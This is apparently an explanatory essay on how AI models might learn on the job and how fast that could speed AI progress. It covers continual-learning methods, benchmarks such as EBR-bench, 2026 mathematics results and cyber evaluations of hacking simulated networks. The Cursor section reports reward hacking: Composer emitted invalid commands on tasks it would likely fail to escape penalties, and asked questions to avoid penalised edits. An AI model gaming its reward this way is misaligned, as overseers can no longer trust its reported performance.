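If Patel and Sutskever are right, takeoff could be fast because copies of an AI can share what they learn. A human accountant can't pass on all of their skill to a thousand colleagues. But if copies of an AI worked as accountants, nurses and engineers, and their developer combined what they learned, one model could learn all those jobs. In June Patel thought such a model might soon become superintelligent in effect, even if nobody improved its learning algorithm. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

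Deployment would also feed on itself. As the model learned more, more firms would want to use it, and more copies would be learning. Suppose 1,000 copies start work, and the number doubles every three months:

| Three-month period | Copies at work | Experience gained in the period | Total experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 | 250 years | 250 years |
| 2nd | 2,000 | 500 years | 750 years |
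| 4th | 8,000 | 2,000 years | 3,750 years |
| 6th | 32,000 | 8,000 years | 15,750 years |
| 8th | 128,000 | 32,000 years | 63,750 years |

Half of the experience comes in the last three months of the two years. The public would see the AI at work from the start, but might have little time to react once it became very capable. A short takeoff could therefore follow a long wait for continual learning. Unlike a software intelligence explosion, this kind of takeoff requires the AI to be working in the economy.

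Several things could slow this down. Much of the experience would be repetitive, since the thousandth accountant sees many of the same problems as the first. Developers would need a way to combine lessons without damaging older skills, and permission to use what copies learned inside customers' firms. Some lessons, such as whether a bridge lasted, would take years to learn. Greenblatt pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast page that if learning efficiently from each example took a lot of computing power, the AI might not improve very quickly.

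Competition could also keep the knowledge divided among companies. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever expected rivals to gain experience in different areas, so one might have the best AI for lawsuits and another the best for some other complicated work. He thought very rapid economic growth was possible but hard to predict, because the world is large and its parts move at different speeds.

Patel expected continual learning to arrive gradually. In June he thought companies would release a poor early version first, which would give people plenty of notice. In December he compared it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 had shown in 2020 and which developers were still improving five years later. He expected companies to announce some form of continual learning in 2026, but thought it might take another five to ten years to match how people learn on the job. He therefore did not expect the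 first company with a working version to pull far ahead of its competitors.

### Would automated research find the missing ability?

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a more gradual route to continual learning. A fictional company keeps training its model after release instead of finishing one version and starting the next. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, explained in a reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast page that the company adds a round of training every week, then every day, and uses more and more data from real work. This is a clumsy solution in early 2027, but AI researchers find better ones by the middle of the year.

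Such training could be useful without matching human learning. An AI accountant that improved overnight might be good enough for most firms, even if it needed many more examples than a person and could not learn during the day. The developer would also have a working system to improve, but would have to check after each update that the model had not picked up bad habits or lost other skills.

Kokotajlo agreed with much of Patel's June essay. By then he thought an intelligence explosion had an even chance of happening by 2028, a year later than he had estimated when he wrote the scenario. They disagreed mainly about when continual learning would arrive, which Patel forecast for 2032 and Kokotajlo for the end of 2028. Kokotajlo expected AI to become a superhuman programmer first and then to automate AI research. Automated research could then produce an advance later in 2028 that had seemed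 likely to come in 2032.

To fit about four years of ordinary progress into one, research would have to go four times as fast on average. In Davidson's 2023 model, automating half of research tasks makes research two to eight times as fast, so a fourfold speedup is possible without automating everything. But this assumes that progress on continual learning depends mostly on the amount of research. If researchers have to watch AI work in real firms for months to find out whether a method works, faster coding will help less.

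Patel answered this argument in December. He thought an AI without a child's ability to learn was very unlikely to discover how to give machines that ability, when people had been trying for most of a century. He argued that a million such AIs doing research would not help if each lacked something essential.

However, inventors do not always need the abilities they build into machines. Engineers design aircraft without being able to fly themselves, and a model that forgets each session could still test thousands of learning algorithms if it kept good records. Patel's argument is stronger for long projects, where a scientist gradually develops a sense of which ideas are promising. Its strength there depends on how much of that judgement a model could get from its original training and notes.

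Greenblatt also expected AI to fully automate AI research before it learned on the job as efficiently as the best people. He estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, and that developers would soon use about 10²⁷ to train a model, more than 3,000 times as many. If an AI learned as well as a person from the same amount of computing, existing chips could make it vastly superhuman almost immediately. AI's poor sample efficiency was therefore one reason this had not happened. Greenblatt thought developers could partly make up for it by using many RL environments and huge amounts of data, and by copying a skill once one model had learned it.

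Sutskever gave a different reason to think that better ideas could come quickly. The researchers who introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, used no more than 64 chips for any one experiment. If small experiments can also reveal the missing learning method, a shortage of chips might not hold back automated researchers. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, so recognising a good idea might take many more chips than finding it.

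### Could a capable AI handle its own deployment?

If AI became as capable as a good employee, it could do much of the work of setting itself up at a firm. Patel argued in December that such an AI would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of the firm's messages and documents within minutes and receive the skills other copies had learned. It would also be less risky to hire, because an employer can't be sure how good a human candidate is, while a new copy of an AI would be identical to one that had already done the job well. Patel took the slow spread of AI in 2025 as evidence that it was not yet this capable.

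The AI Futures Project expected AI to remove outside obstacles as well. It thought superintelligent systems could help companies influence governments to cut red tape, and could help build robots and convert factories. It also expected AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, so AI could have very large effects before ordinary firms adopted it. Like Davidson, it expected the fewest obstacles inside AI companies.

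Narayanan and Kapoor replied that improving an AI's design does not remove limits outside the AI. AI as Normal Technology gave the example of air traffic control, which still relied on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks had become obvious. They also found that AI often sped up parts of a job that were not holding it back. For example, if lawyers on both sides of a case can write more documents, the case may take longer to resolve.

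A capable AI could speed up connecting software, training staff and rewriting procedures. It could prepare an application to a regulator in an hour, but the regulator might still want a year of results from patients or passengers. Self-deployment would therefore make the biggest difference where the user needs no one else's approval, as when an AI laboratory gives a model more of its own research. Sutskever also thought countries with rules friendlier to AI would grow faster.

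## 2025 and 2026: Training models on their own use

According to Dwarkesh Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), AI companies use about 30% to 50% of their computing power to serve customers, and that work currently does little to improve their models. Patel thinks companies are wasting their most valuable data, because only real use reveals what customers want, how their organisations work and which mistakes the model tends to make. He compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who keeps doing classroom case studies but never does an internship.

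Developers have at least three ways to train a model on its own use. They can reward it for work that users accept, train it to keep what it learned during a session, or let it practise in a simulation that it builds itself. Researchers have also measured how much models improve with experience while their weights stay fixed. Results on one such test changed a lot during the second half of 2026.

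### Session memory and weights

A model can store experience in its weights or in the working memory of the current session, which holds a set of numbers for every token the model has read or written. Patel compares the two using Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. Each of its 80 layers stores 2,048 numbers per token, at two bytes each, so its working memory grows by 320 kilobytes per token. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens. The weights take up 16 bits each, so the storage available for each training token is

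70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion = about 0.075 bits

The session therefore uses about 35 million times as much storage per token as the weights do. This is only a rough guide to how much the model knows, since much of the 320 kilobytes may be redundant and training text repeats itself. But it helps explain why a model can use a fact after reading it once in a session, yet may need many examples to learn it in training.

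| | Session memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Storage per token, Llama 3 70B | 320 kilobytes | About 0.075 bits |
| Examples needed | Sometimes one | Usually many |
| Cost of more experience | Memory grows with every token | Size stays the same, but each update requires training |
| Who benefits | One session | Every copy that gets the new weights |
| Main risk | The memory fills up or the session ends | The update damages other skills |

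People often say that new employees take six months to become worth their pay, and some researchers hope that a single session with a model could eventually hold six months of work. Patel estimates that an hour of video takes about a million tokens, so 1,000 hours of video of someone working, or roughly six months of work, would take a billion. Llama 3 70B would need about 330 terabytes of working memory to hold that many tokens, which is about the total memory of 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An agent that handled only text, at a million tokens a day, would still need about 40 terabytes after 125 working days. Newer designs use much less memory per token, and Patel does not think network design is the main obstacle.

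Agents can also write notes or summaries and read them later. Notes take up very little space, but they preserve only the information the model included.

### Rewarding what users accept

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit as they type. Its model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on whether people accept the suggestions. The training repeats a short cycle:

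1. The current model suggests edits to users, or stays silent when no suggestion seems good enough.
2. Each user accepts or ignores what they see.
3. Cursor turns the response into a reward. In a simplified example that the company published, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and silence earns nothing.
4. Training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely, and Cursor releases the new version to collect the next batch of responses.

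If a user accepts a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which equals *p* − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

In September 2025 Cursor reported that a model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones. This is an improvement for the programmer, though much of it could come from the model learning when not to make a suggestion. Collecting the data for each new version took up to two hours. The model would handle about 33 million requests in two hours if they came evenly through the day.

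In March 2026 Cursor described similar training for Composer, its coding agent, which does longer tasks. The company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a comparison with the earlier version, users kept about 2% more of the agent's edits and sent about 3% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid command, so the model began to produce invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided the penalty. Cursor responded by counting those attempts as failures. Composer also learned to ask more questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. A company that updates its model several times a day has to catch such habits just as quickly.

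This is embedded learning, and it takes hours instead of years, but it depends on quick feedback and a huge number of users. Cursor learns within seconds whether someone accepted an edit, but the edit might contain a bug that nobody notices for months. Patel also points out that every successful product of this kind has learned the same thing from millions of people. A single programmer gives Tab far too little data to learn that person's job this way.

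### Robots that learn from their own attempts

A robot company cannot collect 400 million attempts a day, so it has to learn more from each one. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence presented π*0.6, a model that learns from a robot's own work. The model first trains on human demonstrations. The robot then attempts the job, and people sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A value function estimates how close the robot is to finishing, which shows whether each action helped or set it back, and training favours the actions that helped.

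On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the amount of work the robots completed in a given time and roughly halved their failures. The robots made espresso for most of a day, folded laundry in a home they had not seen before and assembled boxes for a factory.

At first Physical Intelligence trained a separate specialist model for each job. In April 2026 it presented π0.7, a general model that matched the specialists at several of those jobs without further training on each. π0.7 had learned partly from data the specialists had collected. This is an example of the pooling Patel predicted in 2025, but it involved only one company's robots and a limited set of tasks.

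### Moving a session's lessons into the weights

Most jobs provide neither millions of quick responses nor a value function made for the task. One possible solution is on-policy self-distillation, in which the same model serves as teacher and student. Suppose an AI has worked on a firm's accounts for a week and has the whole week in its session memory. The developer uses this version as the teacher and the same model without the session as the student. The student therefore has no information about the firm.

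1. The student attempts a task, such as recording the purchase of a printer.
2. At each token, the developer compares the student's probabilities for the next token with those of the teacher, which sees the same attempt and also has the session in view.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

A common form of the loss for one attempt is

*L* = Σₜ KL( *p*(· | *x*, *h*ₜ) ‖ *q*(· | *c*, *x*, *h*ₜ) )

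Here *x* is the task, *h*ₜ is what the student has written before token *t*, and *c* is the content of the session. The student's probabilities are *p* and the teacher's are *q*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The developer averages the loss over many attempts.

If the firm records printers as equipment, the teacher might give "equipment" a 90% chance and "supplies" 10%, while the student gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence at that token is 1.36. Once training raises the student's probability for "equipment" to 85%, the divergence falls to about 0.01.

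The method needs no external score because the teacher's probabilities provide the target. An attempt of 10,000 tokens provides 10,000 comparisons with the teacher, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may provide one score at the end. This extra feedback is one answer to Turing's worry about learning from rewards alone.

A developer could instead train the model to reproduce the week's transcript. Patel objects that people get better at a job by keeping a few useful lessons, not by memorising everything that happened. Self-distillation changes the model only where the session would have led it to act differently, so it should also do less damage to the model's other skills. In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported that a related method, which puts worked examples in the teacher's context, taught models new skills one after another with less forgetting than ordinary training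 on the same examples.

Self-distillation has a weakness when the student makes an error early in an attempt. Everything after the error follows a path the teacher would not have taken, so the teacher's advice about it may help little. Patel mentions a possible remedy in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the error onwards.

A more basic problem is that the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. If the AI got the firm's tax position wrong on Monday and nobody corrected it, training could make the mistake permanent. The developer still needs a way to decide which sessions to keep for training. Patel imagines the user giving a thumbs up or down at the end of each week, but a user might approve accounts that an auditor later rejects.

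Firms also follow different practices, and training a shared model on all of them could confuse it. For example, one firm might record printers as equipment and another as supplies. The developer could keep a small set of extra weights for each customer, but then other customers would not benefit from what each copy had learned. Self-distillation works best for the broad adoption Patel describes if a developer can separate lessons about one firm from lessons about accounting in general, but the loss does not separate them.

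### Practising in a simulation the model builds

EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues presented in 2021, learned Atari video games from about two hours of play each. AlphaZero had known the exact rules of Go and chess, but EfficientZero had to learn how each game worked:

1. It played the real game for a short time and recorded the screens, its actions and the points it scored.
2. It trained a network to summarise each screen, predict how an action would change that summary and estimate the points that would follow.
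3. Before each move, it used these predictions to explore about 50 continuations without touching the real game.
4. It trained itself to choose the moves that looked best, and searched again through old recordings as its predictions improved.

EfficientZero averaged 194% across 26 games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. Very high scores on a few games pulled up the average, but the median was 109%, so it beat the tester on at least half of the games. An earlier DeepMind program needed about 500 times as much play, or roughly six weeks per game, to do about as well.

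Whether this makes EfficientZero a more efficient learner than a person depends on whether imagined moves count as practice. The hours of real play matter more for takeoff speed, because a developer can speed up imagined practice by buying more chips.

Patel calls the equivalent for language models "dreaming" and considers it much more speculative than self-distillation. At the end of a session, a model would use a lot of computing power to build practice tasks from what it had seen, then train on them. In an office, it might build a copy of the firm's purchasing software and practice handling difficult orders overnight.

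Atari games are unusually easy to imagine because the screen shows almost everything that matters, points usually come soon after the action that earned them, and the rules never change. A supplier is harder to imagine because it has private information and may react differently next time. If an AI had seen only suppliers who gave in when pressed, its imagined suppliers might always give in too, and it could rehearse a bad strategy thousands of times. Waymo has the same difficulty with simulated cyclists. Dreaming can therefore help an AI learn more from what it has already observed, but it cannot reveal how a real supplier will behave in a situation the AI has no good basis for predicting.

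### A board game as a test of learning

Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether models get better at an unfamiliar task with practice. The task is *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose it because few people play it, so a model is unlikely to have memorised good strategies, and because it relies mostly on cards and text. The benchmark covers the first five days of the game's campaign, which take an experienced person two to four hours and contain up to 21 objectives.

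A model plays this part of the game repeatedly. It has the rules, can keep notes, and has been told that only its last few games will count. Its weights stay fixed, and software summarises the session when it gets too long, so the model can carry specific lessons from one game to the next only through its notes and these summaries.

On 1 July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 games. All three scored far below an expert who achieved 20 objectives. Newer models did somewhat better than those of a year earlier, but only because they started with higher scores.

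The models made two main mistakes. First, they took too much damage. Damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to damage and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 cards a round and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds. Second, the models tried few different decks, although the best deck might score twice as much as the worst and they had many practice games to experiment in.

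Poor notes explained only part of the problem. The models achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives when Epoch AI gave them advice from an experienced player. A later, more detailed guide helped more.

Newer models then changed the result:

| Date in 2026 | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No improvement over 30 games |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Average score above that of the median person |
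| October | Claude Opus 5.5 | Five more objectives with ten games than with two, in one setting |
| By early December | Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2 | Substantial improvement over ten games |

In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra at first got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. The best human player in the study had also used this card. Older models had used it too, but none had found out how much it could do. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that the researchers then banned the card because it let players avoid much of the planning they wanted to test. GPT-6 Astra's high scores do not by themselves show that it learned during the test, since it might have played well from the start.

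To measure learning separately from skill, Epoch AI compares a model's best score in the last two of ten games with its best score in a separate run of only two games. A model that was simply good at games would do well in both. By this measure, July's models gained nothing from practice or got worse. By October, several leading models gained two or three objectives, and Opus 5.5 gained five in one version of the test. Ou writes in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that the latest three models are the first to improve substantially over ten games, and that they learn almost as much as people do.

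The comparison with people is approximate. Thirteen people completed Epoch AI's human study, all from the personal and professional networks of the test's creators. Their gain is the difference between their scores in the last two games and the first two. They knew that the first games would not count, which might have lowered their early scores and inflated their gains, although Epoch AI saw no sign that anyone was careless. The test may also underestimate AI. An outside audit by Generality Labs in July found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant stories. Epoch AI chose not to make the agents tidy their notes because it wanted to measure whether they would do so unprompted.

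Within about five months, AI went from no measurable learning to nearly human gains on the same game, even though the models' weights did not change during the test. This is strong evidence against treating the July result as a lasting limit. The reason for the improvement is less clear. Developers may have trained the newer models to take better notes, or on many similar games. Epoch AI suggested in July that training focused on such games could raise the scores.

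### Tests closer to work

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests learning in six areas: software engineering, radio signals, disease outbreaks, databases, sales forecasts and strategy games. Each contains a hidden pattern that an AI can discover only through experience. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have confusing names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

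The researchers run each system with its earlier experience and again without it, then calculate

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, its gain is 15 of the 60 points it could have gained, or 25%. This avoids counting what a model already knew how to do as learning.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in view performed best, with a gain of 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad. ACE, a system that maintains a written playbook of lessons, gained only 8.6% and cost more than any other system. Agents often drew strong conclusions from their latest observations or kept an early belief after feedback had shown it was wrong.

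The other models included Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. All three were older than the models that later improved at *Earthborne Rangers*, so these scores are a poor guide to what AI could do by December. The 25% gain is also hard to compare with human learning, because Asawa and colleagues do not know how much even an ideal learner could gain on many of the tasks.

AgentCL, a 2026 benchmark by Shu and colleagues, tests agents on controlled sequences of coding, research and language-reasoning tasks. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes the benchmark as a test of both memory and the ability to combine lessons from different tasks. When a new problem resembles parts of several old ones, an agent that remembers every earlier answer could still fail if it cannot tell which parts to reuse.

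*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to office work. Agents work alongside people with documents and software, and in the main version they must pass each level before starting the next. In October 2026, its results still showed that continual learning was a major difficulty for the software that lets models act as agents.

Results on another set of unfamiliar games have improved quickly. ARC-AGI-3 contains 135 small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that a model could complete a level without understanding why it had succeeded, and then fail to use the lesson later. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% while carrying its own notes forward. On levels it completed, it generally needed fewer actions than the human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra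 on ARC-AGI-3*. The number of actions measures how much experience a player needed, regardless of how much computing power it used to think.

A model that learns a game well may still do poorly at real work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 fell short even though it was one of the three models that improved substantially at *Earthborne Rangers*. The failures could have come from weak learning, poor judgement or something else, so they do not show that more time on the job would have helped.

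### Could a long session replace training?

If a session could hold six months of work, an AI might learn a job without any change to its weights. Several results support this idea. In Continual Learning Bench, keeping the whole history worked better than using systems designed to manage memory. The recent gains at *Earthborne Rangers* and ARC-AGI-3 also came from models whose weights stayed fixed during the test.

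The newest models got substantially better at a complicated card game by using notes and summaries, which counts against Patel's saxophone argument that notes cannot pass on a skill. But a card game suits written lessons unusually well, since "use this card before travelling" is much easier to write down than how to produce a good tone on a saxophone. Much office work probably lies somewhere in between.

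However, a longer memory does not always help. In August, Epoch AI compared sessions summarised at 250,000 tokens with sessions that grew close to each model's limit. With the shorter sessions, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, equal to almost three objectives, and three other models did slightly better, but Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Letting models play 18 games instead of ten had little effect.

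Patel quotes Dario Amodei as saying that a model may do worse at long sessions if its developer trained it on shorter ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills from short tasks might not carry over to long ones, such as building a business. Alternatively, developers might just not have paid for enough training on long sessions yet, a problem they could fix with more computing power.

Patel's better argument for changing the weights is that it can spread lessons from one session to others. When a session ends, its lessons help nobody else unless someone saves them. Developers can copy notes to other sessions, which would work well for a page of advice about one firm. But notes from millions of sessions would soon be too long for any model to read, and many would contradict each other. Training can combine their lessons in the weights without making the model larger.

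Weight updates therefore look unnecessary for learning a limited task over ten or twenty attempts, but more useful for spreading skill across many jobs. Patel expects both to matter by the end of 2027. In his forecast, an AI works with someone for a week, the user approves the result, and the model's developer distils the week's lessons into the next version. Each round lets the AI do slightly different work, which gives it new things to learn. If this happened, AI would improve more from experience after release than from training before it.

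### How long would AI have to spend learning a job?

How quickly an AI can learn from real-world use depends on what it is missing. If it lacks facts about one firm, such as how the firm records printers, it can read the files or ask, which may take only hours or days. If it lacks a skill that many firms need, thousands of copies can collect experience at once, but the developer has to get permission to use the data and move the copies' lessons into a shared model. If it needs to see the results of its decisions, it has to wait for them, however well it learns.

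Suppose an AI must close a firm's monthly accounts ten times before it does the job well, which is about the number of games in Epoch AI's test. At one firm, this would take ten months. At ten firms, copies of the AI could close ten sets of accounts in the first month and share what they learned. But all ten would be first attempts, so the copies couldn't yet learn whether an estimate made in January caused trouble in February. Using ten firms would shorten the learning period a great deal if most lessons were about accounting in general, but much less if they were about following one firm's accounts over time.

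Cursor's model and the board-game players show that AIs can need very different amounts of experience to improve. Tab handles tens of millions of requests between updates, while Fable 5.2 improved within ten games. An AI that needed millions of examples could learn only tasks that were common or that it could replay. An AI that needed only ten could learn from a single employer, although the employer might have to accept ten poor attempts first.

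If the newest results carry over to ordinary work, AI would need about as many attempts as a person to learn a new job. Learning the job would then often take weeks or months, as it does for a new employee, and later copies at the same firm could start with the first copy's notes. That is much shorter than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take to transform the economy, although their forecast also includes the time organisations need to change. Both *Continual Learning Exam* and Hong's trial suggest that, as of late 2026, AI could not yet learn ordinary work as quickly as a person. A better test would give the same model one real job for several months and compare its later work with that of a fresh copy doing the same tasks.

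## 2026: Large gains made before release in mathematics and hacking

In 2026, AI made some of its most surprising gains in mathematics and hacking, where a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. Many of these results came from models their developers had not yet released, so they are some of the best evidence on whether AI can get very far without first working for customers.

### From school contests to the Riemann hypothesis

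In spring 2025 AI could make only small improvements in research mathematics. Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 of them and matched the best known solutions to 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have found any one of the results in a few months.

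The olympiad gold medals followed in July 2025. OpenAI's team had begun preparing only a few months before the contest. Its model gave no answer to the sixth problem, which Scientific American considered a major step towards stopping models from making things up. Less than a year later, AI began to solve famous open problems:

| Date in 2026 | Result | Produced by |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproof of a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about points one unit apart | An unreleased OpenAI model |
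| August | Ten long-standing problems solved or advanced | An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| August | Large advance on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis | An unreleased version of Claude |
| 5 September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | About 10,000 copies of an unreleased OpenAI model |
| 6 October | Papers on 372 open problems | An unreleased OpenAI model |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude |

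OpenAI said it had not trained the model behind May's result specifically for that problem or for mathematics, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem*. The company published the next ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at an existing model's price, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the week of 8 September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

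The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI proved that they do, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began training a new model on 28 August. On 1 September it heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, and set copies of the model to work on all those still open. The copies could run programs and read a stored version of the internet. They found the Navier–Stokes proof after 88 hours, when the model had been in training for just over a week. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every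 step.

People also contributed a good deal. OpenAI's staff asked some groups of copies to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove that they do not. The staff moved copies from other problems to this one after a related question about fluids was solved, and passed useful ideas between groups. The proof also relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The computing cost several million dollars.

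October's results took much less computation, on average the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company had tried about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

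One of October's results proved part of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis states that they lie exactly on its centre line. OpenAI's model proved that there are none in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. About six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude proved the whole hypothesis. For the number of primes below 10²⁴, October's result limits the error in the standard estimate to roughly 10²¹, and November's limits it to roughly 10¹², ignoring smaller factors.

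Alpöge supplied the starting point, which was to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

### How a model can practise without users

A Lean proof derives a theorem from basic axioms, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules. Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. It can write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and their sum as 2(*m* + *n*). If it writes 2(*m* + 2*n*) by mistake, Lean rejects the proof.

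A developer can therefore use Lean's check as the reward in reinforcement learning, as DeepMind did with AlphaProof, and give the model harder theorems as it improves.

If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, a thousand attempts will produce ten proofs on average. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The model can therefore learn from successes that would be too rare to wait for in ordinary work, and failed attempts use up only computing time.

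The checking is also fast. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker got through the entire 17-million-line proof in 28 minutes.

Lean cannot check whether a theorem is the one people meant to prove. For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers could rely on a statement that experts had already vetted in Mathlib, a shared library of Lean mathematics. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's proof proved exactly this statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. The checks took about a day. When Leech and colleagues wrote about October's results, nobody had yet confirmed that all the Lean statements matched the original problems. A model trained on mistranslated theorems could learn to prove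 the wrong things.

It is less certain that OpenAI's model learned nothing from users. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had used OpenAI's products while working on related fluid problems. OpenAI said that nobody had looked at their data to solve Navier–Stokes. It thought it unlikely that anonymised data from their use had helped improve its models, but could not rule this out. Even if it did, learning from two users is very different from the years of deployment that Narayanan and Kapoor expect important work to require.

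### Were the gains in mathematics abrupt?

The Riemann proof surprised forecasters. Just before it, forecasts on the website Metaculus still pointed to about 2035, and in July they had pointed to the 2040s. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that people with excellent forecasting records gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026. After the proof, one prediction market's odds that someone would resolve P versus NP, another of the problems, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low and 50% was an overreaction. Swings this large suggest that people had little idea how close AI was to solving such problems, so their surprise is weak evidence about whether AI's abilities had jumped.

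One part of the Riemann problem does have a long measured trend, because mathematicians have gradually raised the share of zeros that they can prove to be on the centre line. The share passed 40% in 1989 and was still 41.6% in the summer of 2026. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had raised it to 67.2% during a failed attempt to prove the hypothesis itself, and in November the full proof raised it to 100%. This is an abrupt jump in what people know about the zeros. But the earlier trend measured the work of human specialists, so AI could have been improving steadily for years without affecting the figure until it surpassed them.

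Higher spending also explains some of the gain. The group that solved Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that an average result in October took 1 to 20 million tokens, so Navier–Stokes took between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many. No earlier result in the table is known to have had such a large budget, and a somewhat weaker model might have solved the problem with more time or money.

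The best evidence for a sudden improvement in AI itself is OpenAI's description of a "step change" in its new model's performance. But OpenAI gave no scores, so outsiders cannot compare the change with an earlier trend. October's results are also hard to date because the company published them all on one day. The model produced a result on about 9% of the problems it tried. If open problems vary widely in difficulty, a steadily improving model would solve more of them every month, and a developer that waited to publish would release hundreds of results at once. The record fits very fast progress through a series of thresholds at least as well as it fits a sudden jump.

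### Hacking simulated company networks

Hacking is also easy to practise in a laboratory. A developer can let a model attack a copy of some software, then restore the copy to its original state. The developer can tell that the model got in if it finds a hidden piece of text, called a flag.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests of a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level flag challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested it on *The Last Ones*, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take people an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

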